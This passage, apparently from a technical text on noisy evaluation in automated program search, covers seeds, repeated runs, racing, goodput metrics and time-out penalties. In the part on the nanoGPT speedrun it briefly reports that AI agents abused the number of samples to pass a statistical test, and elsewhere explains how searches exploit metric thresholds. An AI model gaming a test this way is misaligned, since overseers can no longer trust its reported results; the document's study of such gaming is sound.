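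A simulator imitates the processor step by step, including its caches. It returns the same number of cycles for the same program every time, and that number includes delays from slow fetches, which an instruction count misses. Simulators are very slow, so Mytkowicz and colleagues had to use smaller inputs for their simulated processor than for the real ones. A search that relies on a simulator also optimizes for the simulated chip, which may differ from the real one in details that affect running time.

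A repeatable running time can still depend on luck. When Mytkowicz and colleagues changed the link order on the simulator, the apparent effect of O3 on one program ranged from a 20 percent slowdown to a 10 percent speedup. The simulator had no background processes, heat or timer error, but link order still changed the program's memory layout. The program's speed depended on whether one frequently used loop happened to fit into a single cache line.

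Energy use is often not an independent check on speed. In *PerfArena*, rankings by energy and by time were nearly the same on both sets of tasks, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.97. For one set, energy was the running time multiplied by the average power, which hardly varied between programs.

STOKE's two-stage approach is probably the most practical. A steady proxy can narrow thousands of candidates to a few, which can then be timed carefully. With 20 finalists, even a 30-minute protocol like the one for CUDA-L1 takes only ten hours on one GPU. The proxy still has to be accurate enough to keep the fastest program among those 20.

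## Random seeds, stochastic simulators and repeated runs

Running times vary because conditions on the computer change, but some other scores vary because the evaluation itself involves chance. Neural network training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, and a network simulator may generate traffic at random times. Two runs of the same candidate then get different scores even on a perfectly steady machine.

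A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so an evaluator with a fixed seed should return the same score every time, though achieving this can take some work. For a series of experiments on a small language model, Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, set the seed for Python's own generator, for the machine learning library PyTorch and for PyTorch's generators on the GPU. In a separate project this had not made runs fully repeatable, and Thomas also had to restrict PyTorch to deterministic methods. When runs with the same seed differ, the usual cause is rounding. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run. It rounds each partial sum, so the total depends slightly on the order. These differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

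### Fixed, fresh and shared seeds

Fixing the seed makes a score repeatable, but not accurate. To see why, split the score of program $i$ on seed $r$ into three parts:

$$\text{score}_{ir} = q_i + a_r + b_{ir}$$

Here $q_i$ is the true quality of program $i$, $a_r$ is how much seed $r$ favors every program, and $b_{ir}$ is how much it favors program $i$ in particular. In a network simulator, one seed might produce light traffic, which raises every candidate's score ($a_r$). The same seed might also produce bursts 12 milliseconds apart, which happens to suit a candidate that waits 12 milliseconds before sending ($b_{ir}$).

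The fixed-seed dilemma is the choice between scoring every candidate on one seed and drawing a new seed for every run. With one seed, $a$ is the same for all candidates and can't affect which one wins, but the search still selects for a favorable $b$, just as it selects for luck on a fixed test set. Rerunning the winner on that seed returns the same inflated score. Drawing new seeds exposes this luck, but $a$ then differs between runs too, which makes the comparison much noisier.

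*Shared seeds* avoid most of it. In each round, the evaluator draws new seeds and runs both the candidate and the incumbent on them. Then $a$ cancels within each pair, and $b$ averages out over many pairs. Simulation specialists call this *common random numbers*.

How many runs does a comparison take? Suppose single runs vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each program gets $n$ runs on its own fresh seeds. The average of $n$ runs has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the difference between two such averages has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. A difference $d$ is two standard errors away from zero when

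$$d = 2\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

With $\sigma = 2$ percent and $d = 1$ percent, each program needs 32 runs. If $d$ is half as large, each needs 128. With shared seeds, only the variation in $b$ affects the comparison. If $a$ accounts for three quarters of the variance, $b$ has a standard deviation of 1 percent, and eight runs per program are enough for $d = 1$ percent.

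| Seeds | Noise in a difference, one run each | Runs per program to separate 1% | Does a lucky score survive a rerun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed seed | 1.4% | No number is enough | Yes |
| Fresh seed for every run | 2.8% | 32 | No |
| Fresh seeds, shared by both programs | 1.4% | 8 | No |

These are the minimum numbers of runs. If the true difference is exactly $d$, the measured difference will be less than two standard errors in half of all experiments. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes about twice as many runs, 65 instead of 32.

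Pairing can also fail without anyone noticing. If an edit adds a layer to a neural network, the program draws extra random numbers during set-up, which shifts every later draw. The same seed then gives the rest of the network different initial weights, so the two programs no longer have much of their random variation in common. Using a separate random number generator for each purpose reduces the problem. An easy check is to run both programs on the same eight seeds and see whether their scores rise and fall together.

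### Loops that decide on a single run

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model. The agent tests each edit with one five-minute training run. It keeps the edit if the model's loss on held-out text falls and reverts it otherwise. The agent follows a plain text file that sets out its task, constraints and stopping conditions. Fortune (2026) quotes critics who said Karpathy had done little more than rediscover part of AutoML, the automated tuning that large AI labs have used for years.

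The loss here is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that one session cut the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9773 in 89 experiments, and another cut it from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in 126.

One of the first session's improvements was a new random seed, number 137. In the second session, the same seed didn't help, and neither did a 5 percent warm-up period that had looked useful before. An algorithm's true quality is its average over seeds, so changing the seed can't improve it, and any measured gain is luck. Changing only the seed is therefore a useful test of a search. If that can produce a win, any edit that wins by a similar amount needs more runs.

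Most of the total gain was still probably real. The edits came from experiments on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model. The time needed to train the larger model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Luck with one seed would not carry over to a model with different initial weights and twice as many layers. The 11 percent saving is for all the changes together, though, so a few of them could be useless.

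The same kind of loop did much worse at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. There the agent was tuning a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, a task where guessing gets 50 percent. Its best result, and the only one above chance, was 50.8 percent in experiment 18. In experiment 29 the agent tried to get back to that result and scored 45.4 percent. It then returned to the recipe from experiment 18 and added tweaks, each of which scored slightly better than the step before, but the results drifted back below chance. Running experiment 18 a second time might have prevented the wasted experiments that followed.

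More careful loops do more runs after a first win. *autoresearch needs a contract*, a developer's account, describes a new cost function for choosing routes that beat the old one by 0.84 points on three groups of seeds, with a 95 percent interval from −5.17 to +6.84. On 12 new seeds the difference was −0.35, with an interval from −1.10 to +0.39, and the developer discarded the change. The first interval is so wide partly because three measurements give a poor estimate of their spread. To account for this, the usual formula extends the interval by 4.3 standard errors on each side, compared with 2.2 for twelve measurements. Going from three measurements to twelve therefore narrows the interval more than the square root of the number of runs would suggest.

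Another branch of the same project led by 0.47 points on three seeds and trailed by 0.69 on six. The six-seed test also doubled the search budget and changed the time horizon, so the reversal might not be due to the seeds.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as fast as possible. (This loss is on a different scale from Karpathy's.) The loss varies from run to run, so a recipe that usually ends at 3.281 will sometimes finish below 3.28. The contest's rules, in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), therefore require enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, at a significance level of 1 percent.

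Jordan and colleagues waive the test for entries that only make the code run faster without changing the training method, since those should not affect the loss. Records 22 to 25 were accepted under this exception. When the holder of one of them ran the statistics, at least two had an average loss of 3.281, and the other two probably did as well. Jordan and colleagues traced the likely cause to a numerical constant that Jordan had changed while retiming an earlier record. They let the records stand because reverting the constant would probably fix them.

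In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect ran two AI agents on the contest's optimizer track, where the score is the number of training steps needed to reach 3.28. Entrants may change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights), its schedules, the initial weights and some settings. Results must again meet a statistical threshold, to stop people from searching for a lucky seed. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, while GPT-5.5 reached 2,950. The company's archive, *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, holds 10,428 runs.

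The winning recipes had accumulated some harmful components. When Claude removed components one at a time and retuned some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record. The harmful components may have been accepted by luck, or they may have been useful at first and become harmful after later changes. The step counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

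In August the company ran a larger experiment, with 153 searches by 18 models, and tightened the rules. Agents in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an agent that claims a record now has to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds it can't change, and the average loss has to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A recipe whose true average loss is exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about one time in a thousand.

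The contest's noise level follows from that figure. A one-in-a-thousand result lies 3.1 standard errors from the mean, so the margin of 0.0014 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.00046 for eight runs and a standard deviation of about 0.0013 for one. That standard deviation is only 0.04 percent of the loss, but it is enough to matter. An agent allowed to run 16 seeds and submit the best eight would lower its average loss by about 0.001, most of the margin, without improving anything.

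The same noise estimate can be used to check the two earlier cases. Comparing one recipe with a fixed target takes $4\sigma^2/d^2$ runs, half as many as comparing two recipes, so if the main track is about as noisy, roughly seven runs would have been enough to detect an average of 3.281. In Karpathy's second session, noise of 0.04 percent would be about 0.0004 bits per byte, and the best of 126 equally good candidates would appear to gain about 0.001 by luck. The reported gain was 0.028. The true noise could be several times larger, because his runs were much shorter and had a time limit, which makes the loss also depend on the speed of the machine, but it would have to be nearly 30 times larger to explain the whole gain.

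The way a contest verifies results can affect its scores. The optimizer track had accepted the August experiment's starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the same recipe needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter test. That 40-step difference, with no change in the recipe, is two-thirds the size of the May record's 60-step improvement. Comparing a new record under one test with an old record under another could therefore produce a false gain or hide a real one.

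### How agents dealt with the noise

Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 searches, the agent made its own measurement, and these searches tended to rank near the top of the results. In 42, the agent also found that the same recipe on the same seed gives slightly different losses because GPUs are not deterministic. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so several agents switched to comparing recipes on a shared seed.

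This step is sensible, but the measurement doesn't fully justify it. Small variation between reruns shows that a seed's effect on one recipe is stable, but not that two recipes respond to the seed in the same way, which is what makes $a$ cancel. The stable effect could be mostly $b$, in which case a shared seed would help very little and give the agent unwarranted confidence. For small changes to the optimizer, the effects probably do overlap, since both recipes start from the same weights and see the same data.

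Unlike the loops that kept lucky results, the weaker models rejected ideas too quickly, dropping whole families of them after one bad seed and treating their own crashes as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. The stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds, used eight only when the expected gain justified the extra runs, and retested old failures after the recipe changed.

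The result of a search is also random, so comparing two search methods raises the same difficulty. Two searches by the same model with the same software were typically 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which implies a standard deviation of about 48 steps if the results are roughly normal. Claude Opus 5 ended at 2,920 steps and Kimi K3 at 2,930. By the formula, separating two models that differ by 10 steps would take more than 180 searches with each, and Prime Intellect ran at least three for most models. The final records also came after different amounts of time, so the 24-hour figure is only a guide. Prime Intellect claims only that the models fall into clear tiers, which seems right for gaps of several hundred steps.

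### Where to spend repeated runs

A search can't afford 32 runs of every candidate. It doesn't have to, because choosing a good candidate takes far fewer runs than proving that it is better. Take the earlier case in which candidates' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 percent and single runs with one of 2 percent, and suppose that the budget is 128 runs:

| Runs per candidate | Candidates tried | Winner's measured lead over the average | Winner's real lead |
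|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 64 | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 32 | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 16 | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 16 | 8 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 32 | 4 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Four runs per candidate works best here, and anything from two to eight is nearly as good. With one run per candidate, the search loses about a fifth of the possible gain but reports by far the largest improvement. Thirty-two runs per candidate makes the reported improvement accurate, but the winner is mediocre. If writing a candidate takes about as many resources as running it, the best number of repeats goes up, because an extra run then takes few resources compared with an extra candidate.

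*Racing* does better than any fixed number of repeats because it drops clear losers early and gives most of the runs to close contenders. Oded Maron and Andrew Moore introduced the idea in the 1990s for choosing between machine learning models. All candidates start with a few runs each. The evaluator then computes a confidence interval for each candidate's average score and drops any candidate whose whole interval lies below the leader's. The remaining candidates get more runs, and the process repeats until one is left or the budget runs out.

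Suppose that 20 candidates are in the race with $\sigma = 2$ percent. One trails the best by 1 percent, four trail it by 2 percent and fourteen by 4 percent. The formula gives two runs for a gap of 4 percent, eight for 2 percent and 32 for 1 percent. The race therefore needs about $14 \times 2 + 4 \times 8 + 2 \times 32 = 124$ runs, compared with 640 if every candidate got 32. A real race needs wider intervals, and so more runs, because it checks many candidates many times and each check could drop the best one by mistake. Running all survivors on the same new seeds in each round offsets some of this increase.

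If the last two candidates in a race are equally good, no number of runs will separate them, so the race needs a stopping rule. For example, the search can set the smallest difference that matters and keep the simpler program when the two differ by less than that.

Racing also saves less computation when the candidates' scores are close together, as they often are late in a search. If all 20 candidates scored within 1 percent of the best, the race would take about as much computation as running each one 32 times.

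### Three frameworks on a noisy network simulator

In one of their ten tasks, Cheng and colleagues observed how search frameworks behave under uncontrolled noise. The task used NS3, which simulates a data network packet by packet. The candidates were rules for how fast computers in a data center should send data, and the score rewarded high throughput and short queues. The simulator started each data flow at a random moment within a 10-millisecond window, so the same rule could get different scores.

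The table shows the final scores, averaged over three searches, with the standard deviation between searches. The published human design scored 68.97.

| Framework | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 92.2 ± 4.8 | 115.2 ± 13.2 |
| GEPA | 69.0 ± 0.0 | 74.5 ± 9.5 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 89.5 ± 18.7 | 84.7 ± 7.7 |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the differences to how each framework handles noise. GEPA compares each proposal with its parent on a small batch. This comparison rejected 89 to 97 percent of the proposals, and they argue that some were valid and were rejected because of noise. ShinkaEvolve asks a language model every ten iterations to summarize what has worked and adds the advice to later prompts, so the prompts can keep recommending a change that scored well early by luck. They report a difference of 14.71 points between identical runs. OpenEvolve keeps a varied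 population of programs and draws parents from across it, so a lucky program is only one parent among many, and its children's scores soon show whether the idea was any good.

The account of GEPA is plausible but incomplete. If noise affects two programs equally, the better one loses a comparison at most half the time. Noise alone therefore cannot produce a 90 percent rejection rate in a fair comparison, and most of the rejected programs were probably no better than their parents, like most of the later rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiments. Still, GEPA with GPT-5 ended all three searches at exactly the human design's score, apparently without finding a replacement, while the other frameworks found much higher-scoring programs on the same task. GEPA must have missed better programs, either because it rejected them or because it never proposed them.

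The evidence that a population smooths the noise is mixed. OpenEvolve's results varied much less than ShinkaEvolve's with GPT-5, but more with Gemini 3. ShinkaEvolve's standard deviation of 7.7 over three searches fits a gap of 13 to 15 points between the best and the worst, so the 14.71 points may well come from those runs. OpenEvolve's standard deviation of 13.2 implies a gap of at least 23. Three searches are too few to estimate a spread well, and part of the spread comes from the language model, which proposes different programs each time, rather than the simulator.

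OpenEvolve had the best average with both models. Some of that lead could be the winner's curse, since a framework that scores every program in full and keeps the highest score has more chances to keep a lucky score than one that rejects nine proposals in ten. Its 30-point lead over ShinkaEvolve with Gemini 3 looks too large to explain that way, but the 3-point lead with GPT-5 is well within the noise.

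Another task, Telemetry Repair, has a different kind of noise. Network devices report how much traffic they carry, and a candidate program has to find and correct the wrong reports. The errors are in the input data, so running a program again on the same data doesn't help. This is closer to luck with test items, because a program may fit the particular errors in the data. Cheng and colleagues attribute OpenEvolve's success on this task to its small edits, which led to simpler code, 174 lines compared with 868 for GEPA. OpenEvolve's best program with Gemini 3 relied on the physical rule that traffic entering a point has to equal traffic leaving it, which holds whatever the errors are.

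With Gemini 3, OpenEvolve scored 0.954 on this task, ShinkaEvolve 0.918 and GEPA 0.850. With GPT-5, all three scored between 0.916 and 0.930, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05. It would take more than 60 searches with each framework to tell the best of these scores from the worst, so the GPT-5 results neither support nor contradict the explanation about simple code.

### Medians and delayed advice

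For noisy evaluators, Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring each candidate by the median of several runs and waiting longer before turning results into advice for later prompts. The longer wait follows from how ShinkaEvolve works, because advice drawn from ten noisy scores mostly reflects luck and becomes less misleading as more runs go into it.

The median of repeated runs protects against freak scores. In the made-up evaluator described earlier, one measurement in 1,000 goes badly wrong and adds 50 percent or more to the score. If a search runs each of 1,000 candidates once, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets a freak score and wins. The median of three runs goes wrong only if at least two of them do, which happens about three times in a million, so the same search has a 0.3 percent chance of a freak winner. Averaging three runs offers little protection, because a single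 error of 150 percent still raises the average by 50 percent.

With normally distributed noise, the median of three runs is slightly less precise than the average, with a standard error of $0.67\sigma$ compared with $0.58\sigma$. The larger risk, as with running times, is that the median may discard an outlier that the candidate itself caused, for example if a sending rule jams the network under one traffic pattern in five. An evaluator can guard against this by also requiring a minimum score on every run.

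### Letting lucky candidates die

A search can also limit how long a lucky score affects it. Evolutionary searches keep a population of fixed size, so each new candidate replaces an old one. If the search always removes the worst-scoring candidate, one with a very lucky score stays almost indefinitely and keeps producing offspring.

Real, Aggarwal, Huang and Le (2019), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched for neural network designs using scores from noisy training runs. Their search removed the oldest candidate, however good its score, a rule called *ageing*. A design could therefore last only through its descendants, each of which had to be trained and scored again. Real et al. suggested that this favors designs that do well repeatedly over designs that did well once.

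Suppose the population has 100 members, and in each step the search draws 25 of them at random and copies the best one with a small change. A candidate with an unbeatable lucky score is drawn in about a quarter of the steps, so it produces about 25 offspring before it ages out. If its true quality is ordinary, most of the offspring will get ordinary scores and the line will die out. Without ageing, it would keep producing a quarter of all new programs for the rest of the search.

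Ageing also discards good candidates, so the search must keep a record of everything it has found. Picking the highest score from that record at the end would bring back the winner's curse, so the finalists need new runs before one is chosen.

For a loop with a single incumbent, rerunning the incumbent every round has a similar effect. If its first score was three standard deviations too high and the evaluator averages in eight new runs, the average is only a third of a standard deviation too high. Both methods need new random draws. With a fixed seed, the incumbent's eight new runs would all repeat the first score, and an offspring that behaves just like its parent would get the same inflated score.

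## Thresholds, cut-offs and tolerances

Repeated runs make a score steadier, but a threshold can undo much of the benefit. With response-time limits, solver time-outs and rounding tolerances in geometric constructions, as with the 60-minute deadline described earlier, a tiny random difference can push a candidate across the threshold. A candidate also gets the same credit however it crosses the threshold, so a search will find ways to cross it that don't help the user.

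### How a limit magnifies noise

Suppose a service's tail latency, the response time that only the slowest 1 percent of requests exceed, must be at most 200 milliseconds. A candidate's measured tail latency averages 205 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds between trials. The candidate's average is over the limit, but it passes whenever noise lowers the measurement by at least 5 milliseconds, which happens in about 16 percent of trials. The probability that it passes at least once in 20 trials is $1 - 0.84^{20}$, or about 97 percent.

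A search rarely tests one program 20 times, but it often tests 20 near-copies of a program. If their noise is independent, at least one copy will almost certainly pass, just as a single program would almost certainly pass at least once in 20 tests. If a pass earns 100 points and a failure earns none, latency noise of less than 3 percent produces a standard deviation of 37 points in the score.

The best-scoring candidates also tend to lie close to the limit. A server that groups more requests together usually handles more of them per second, but each one waits longer. If candidates that meet the latency limit are scored by requests per second, a program with a true latency of 205 milliseconds that passes by luck will often beat one that really meets the limit at 195.

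Averaging several trials before applying the limit helps a great deal. So does a stricter limit, but it rejects many good candidates:

| Rule | One candidate at 205 ms passes | At least one of 20 such candidates passes | A candidate at 195 ms passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, limit 200 ms | 16% | 97% | 84% |
| Average of 4 trials, limit 200 ms | 2.3% | 37% | 98% |
| Average of 9 trials, limit 200 ms | 0.1% | 3% | 99.9% |
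| One trial, limit 190 ms | 0.1% | 3% | 16% |

### Goodput in language-model serving

More trials don't help when a candidate crosses the line by a trick. The clearest examples come from servers that run language models for many users at once. A model produces its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and providers set limits on the wait for the first token and on the gaps between later ones. *Goodput* is the amount of work per second that meets these limits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*, write it as

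$$\text{goodput} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r} \mathbb{1}\left(t_i \le d_i \text{ for every token } i\right) n_r$$

where $T$ is the length of the test, $n_r$ is the number of tokens in answer $r$, $t_i$ is the time at which token $i$ arrives and $d_i$ is its deadline. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if every token is on time and 0 otherwise. An answer of 500 tokens with one token a millisecond late therefore counts for as much as no answer at all.

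Each token after the first usually has to arrive within a fixed time of the one before it. Delivering one token early therefore brings forward the deadline for the next, and a server can meet more deadlines by holding tokens back. Suppose the limit is 200 milliseconds per gap. The server produces ten tokens at intervals of 50 milliseconds, then breaks the limit by stalling for a second while it handles another user's request. A buffer between the server and the user could instead release one token every 150 milliseconds. The tenth token would go out at 1,350 milliseconds and the eleventh, which the server finished at 1,450, would go out at 1,500. Every gap would then be within the limit, although no token would reach the user sooner and most would arrive later.

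Wang and colleagues tried such a buffer on a real server. The gaps became nearly constant, but throughput and the total time a user would spend waiting with nothing to read didn't change.

The other trick is to abandon requests. Once a request has missed its deadline, finishing it adds nothing to goodput but still uses capacity. Suppose a server can handle 10 requests per second, 12 arrive each second, and each must finish within 5 seconds. If the server takes them in order, the queue grows by two requests per second. After 25 seconds, every new request waits longer than 5 seconds, and goodput falls to zero. A server that drops late requests before working on them can keep finishing about 10 per second on time, but the users who sent the other two get no answer.

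In such an overload, some users lose out under any policy, and turning a few away at once may be the kindest choice. But goodput gives just as much credit for abandoning a request that would have been one second late. This incentive also shows up in practice. *Beyond Greedy Chunking* (2026), which describes a new scheduler, notes that a simple earliest-deadline rule may keep working on long requests that have already missed their limits, which blocks new arrivals and lowers goodput.

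A scheduler can raise goodput without dropping requests by letting long ones miss their latency limits. *Cascade* (2026) reports that serving the shortest jobs first gives strong goodput but is unfair on every workload tested, and that the existing scheduler QoServe meets more limits by putting long requests behind short ones. *Cascade* therefore also reports how evenly requests in each length class meet their limits.

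### Smooth goodput

Wang and colleagues propose a replacement that changes both the deadlines and the credit. Token $i$ is due at $d_i = V i$, where $V$ is the time a user needs to read one token. A user's waiting time is the delay of the latest token relative to its deadline,

$$l_r = \max_i\,(t_i - d_i)$$

and each answer earns its length minus a penalty for that wait:

$$\text{smooth goodput} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_r \left(n_r - \alpha f(l_r)\right)$$

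Here $f$ is an increasing function of the wait and $\alpha$ sets how much waiting matters. The formula uses the maximum because a user who has already waited can't get that time back, even if later tokens come quickly.

Holding tokens back no longer helps, since a late release can raise $t_i$ but can't change $d_i$. This is true only if the clock starts when the user sends the request. If it started with the first token, a server could postpone every later deadline by delaying that token.

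The incentive to drop requests becomes weaker but does not disappear. With $\alpha = 5$, the value in their experiments, and $f$ equal to the wait in seconds, a 100-token answer scores 90 points after a 2-second wait, instead of zero. After more than 20 seconds, the same answer scores below zero, so dropping the request again gives a higher score if the evaluator assigns dropped requests zero. The evaluator needs a separate penalty for requests that never finish.

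The proposal's experiments were small, with a 7-billion-parameter model running on one GPU. The load was raised to 9 requests per second, far more than the server could handle. Throughput rose and then leveled off, while smooth goodput rose and then fell as users waited longer for their first token. Ordinary goodput also falls under overload, so this doesn't show that the new score is better. A closer comparison tracked a single request with and without *chunked prefill*, which splits the processing of a long new prompt into pieces so that other users' answers don't stall. Chunking removed most of the stalls, but the user would not have noticed many of them because there was still unread text.

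Whether a user notices a stall depends on how fast they read. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who receives ten tokens quickly and then doesn't mind a one-second pause. *Tropical* (2026) makes the same argument with 20 tokens. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) gives 6 tokens per second as a typical reading speed. At that speed, ten tokens take 1.7 seconds to read, so the pause is harmless. At 20 tokens per second, the default in the smooth-goodput experiments, they take half a second to read and the user waits for another half. A program that reads the output waits for nearly the whole second.

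Agrawal and colleagues warn that averages hide stalls that badly degrade interactive use, and they too recommend a measure based on deadlines. The two groups therefore probably disagree about where to set the deadlines rather than whether to use them, and neither tested its choice on users.

### What 2026 work means by goodput

Recent serving research has mostly kept the hard limits, but it uses "goodput" for two quantities. NVIDIA's *Benchmark Goodput with AIPerf* counts completed requests per second that meet every limit. *SLO-Guard* (Lysenstøen, 2026) adds up the tokens of such requests, as in the first formula above. *SARA* (2026), by contrast, looks for the highest request rate at which a set share of requests meets the limits, and *Beyond Greedy Chunking* likewise allows at most 1 percent of requests to be late.

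A search can raise a count of on-time requests by abandoning late ones. Doing so doesn't help a server meet a requirement to keep 99 percent of requests on time, provided the evaluator counts abandoned requests as late. That requirement also has a cut-off, so a server with 1.1 percent of requests late fails at a load where one with 0.9 percent passes.

Moving the limit can also change the size of a gain. *Native Dual Pools or Shared Paging* (2026) compares ways of organizing a server's memory, with limits estimated from the measured requests. In one setting, a design's goodput was 59 percent below its rival's when the limits came from the rival's requests, and 29 percent below when they came from both designs' requests together. In each of the five settings listed, the same design led under both choices, so the ranking depended less on the limits than the percentages did. If a candidate's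 own slow requests help set the limit, the limit becomes easier for that candidate to meet. *ECO* (2026) avoids this by taking the limits from a baseline run and keeping them fixed through the search and the held-out tests.

The program that generates the test load can also make a limit easier to meet. Some generators send a new request only after the previous one has finished, so an overloaded server receives less work and its tail latency looks acceptable. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) requires a generator that keeps sending requests whether or not earlier ones have finished, and measurements that start only after the server's memory has filled.

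### Time-outs in algorithm configuration

Solvers for hard combinatorial problems need a time limit because some runs would otherwise last for years. A common example is a SAT solver, which decides whether any assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies a logical formula. *Algorithm configuration* is the search for the solver settings that work best on a set of such problems, and its metric needs a rule for scoring runs that were cut off.

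The usual answer is the *penalized average runtime*. With a limit of $L$ seconds and $N$ problems,

$$\text{PAR}k = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{solved}} t + kL \times \text{number of time-outs}\right)$$

PAR10, which counts a time-out as ten times the limit, is the most common metric for selecting among algorithms, according to *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020). The SAT Competition uses PAR2, which counts a time-out as twice the limit.

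Suppose the limit is 300 seconds and two solvers each average 20 seconds on 99 of 100 problems. On the last problem, solver A takes 299 seconds and solver B would take 301. Their PAR10 scores are 22.8 and 49.8 seconds, so a two-second difference on one problem makes B look more than twice as slow. Even if B solved the other 99 problems instantly, it would score 30, which is still worse than A's score. A few seconds of timing noise could reverse the result in a second test.

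The effect on a search is larger if several problems lie near the time limit. Suppose 5 of the 100 problems time out in half of all runs, independently. Variation in the number of time-outs alone then gives the PAR10 score a standard deviation of about 30 seconds, while making a solver 10 percent faster on the other 95 problems improves its score by only 2 seconds. Most of the score differences will therefore come from the five borderline problems, and the search will tune for them.

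Dropping the penalty creates a different problem, because PAR1 treats a failure like a success at the last second. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, show what this implies for a user who pays for computing time and receives a value $v$ for each answer. In their model, a solved problem is worth $v - t$ and a time-out costs the time limit $L$, with all amounts in seconds of computing. PAR1 corresponds to $v = 0$, so the answer has no value and the user has no reason to run the solver. By the same arithmetic, PAR2 corresponds to $v = L$ and PAR10 to $v = 9L$. The penalty is therefore less arbitrary than it looks, but few users would choose PAR10 on the basis that an answer is worth exactly nine time limits to them.

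The median doesn't solve the problem either. In preliminary tests for *ParamILS* (2014), an early configuration program, minimizing the median produced settings that timed out on a large share of the problems, though always on fewer than half. The median doesn't depend on how much slower the runs above it are, so a solver can time out on 49 percent of the problems without worsening its score.

When methods differ widely, their ranking is the same under any of these penalties. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares three methods that solved 89, 175 and 213 of 240 problems, and PAR1, PAR2 and PAR10 all rank them in the same order. The risk of a false gain is greatest late in a search, when candidates differ by one or two time-outs. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) uses a model to rewrite parts of a solver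 and evaluates the results by PAR2 and by the number of problems solved. Both scores jump when a run crosses the time limit.

### When the deadline is uncertain

Graham and colleagues replace the penalty with a *utility function* $u(t)$, which starts at 1 for an instant answer and falls towards 0 as the running time grows. They derive this from six assumptions about a user's preferences. Four are close to the standard axioms of decision theory. The other two are that faster runs are at least as good as slower ones and that solving a problem is better than failing to solve it. A solver's score is its average utility.

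A smooth function is often more realistic than a step, even for a user who only cares about meeting a deadline, because the user may not know exactly when the deadline will be. If the answer is worth 1 before the deadline and 0 after it, then the expected value of an answer at time $t$ is

$$u(t) = P(\text{deadline} > t)$$

If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $L$, the utility falls linearly from 1 to 0 over that range. If the user knows only that the average deadline is $L$, Graham and colleagues recommend the distribution that assumes the least beyond that, which gives $u(t) = e^{-t/L}$. With $L = 300$ seconds, solver A's slow run is then worth 0.369 and solver B's 0.367, so the two-second difference has almost no effect on the comparison.

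The same idea applies to the service with the 200-millisecond limit. If the true limit could be anywhere from 180 to 220 milliseconds, a 5-millisecond error in the latency changes the score by an eighth of the full credit. With the sharp limit, the same error could change the score from no credit to full credit, or the reverse.

Utility also makes it safe to stop long runs. An average running time can depend on one run in a thousand that lasts for months, and no one can rule out such a run without waiting. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023) point out in *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* that very long runs contribute almost nothing when utility is bounded. In the example, a run that lasts 1,500 seconds has a utility below 0.007, so stopping runs at that point can't change the average by more than 0.007.

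Formal guarantees still require a lot of computation. To estimate one solver's utility to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, the general bound from 2022 requires about 2,800 runs of up to 18 minutes each. A practical search can use far fewer runs, but without the guarantee. In *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025) improved one of the guaranteed methods until, in tests with four solvers, it performed about as well as SMAC, a widely used method with no such guarantee.

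Choosing the utility function is the harder problem. On a dataset of 972 settings for one SAT solver, Graham and colleagues picked the best setting under one utility function and scored it under another. The chosen setting kept between 63 and 99.8 percent of the available utility, depending on the pair of functions. They also rescored one track of the 2021 SAT Competition and found a different top three under every function they tried. So a smooth score removes the jump, but a search that uses it can still optimize for the wrong goal. A team that can't settle on one function should at least check whether its winner still ranks first under several plausible ones.

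### Rounding errors in mathematical search

Mathematical constraints are exact, but computers usually round. Two circles that just touch may appear to overlap by a tiny amount, so an evaluator with no tolerance would reject correct constructions. Adding a tolerance means accepting some constructions that are slightly wrong, and a search for the highest score will use the full tolerance.

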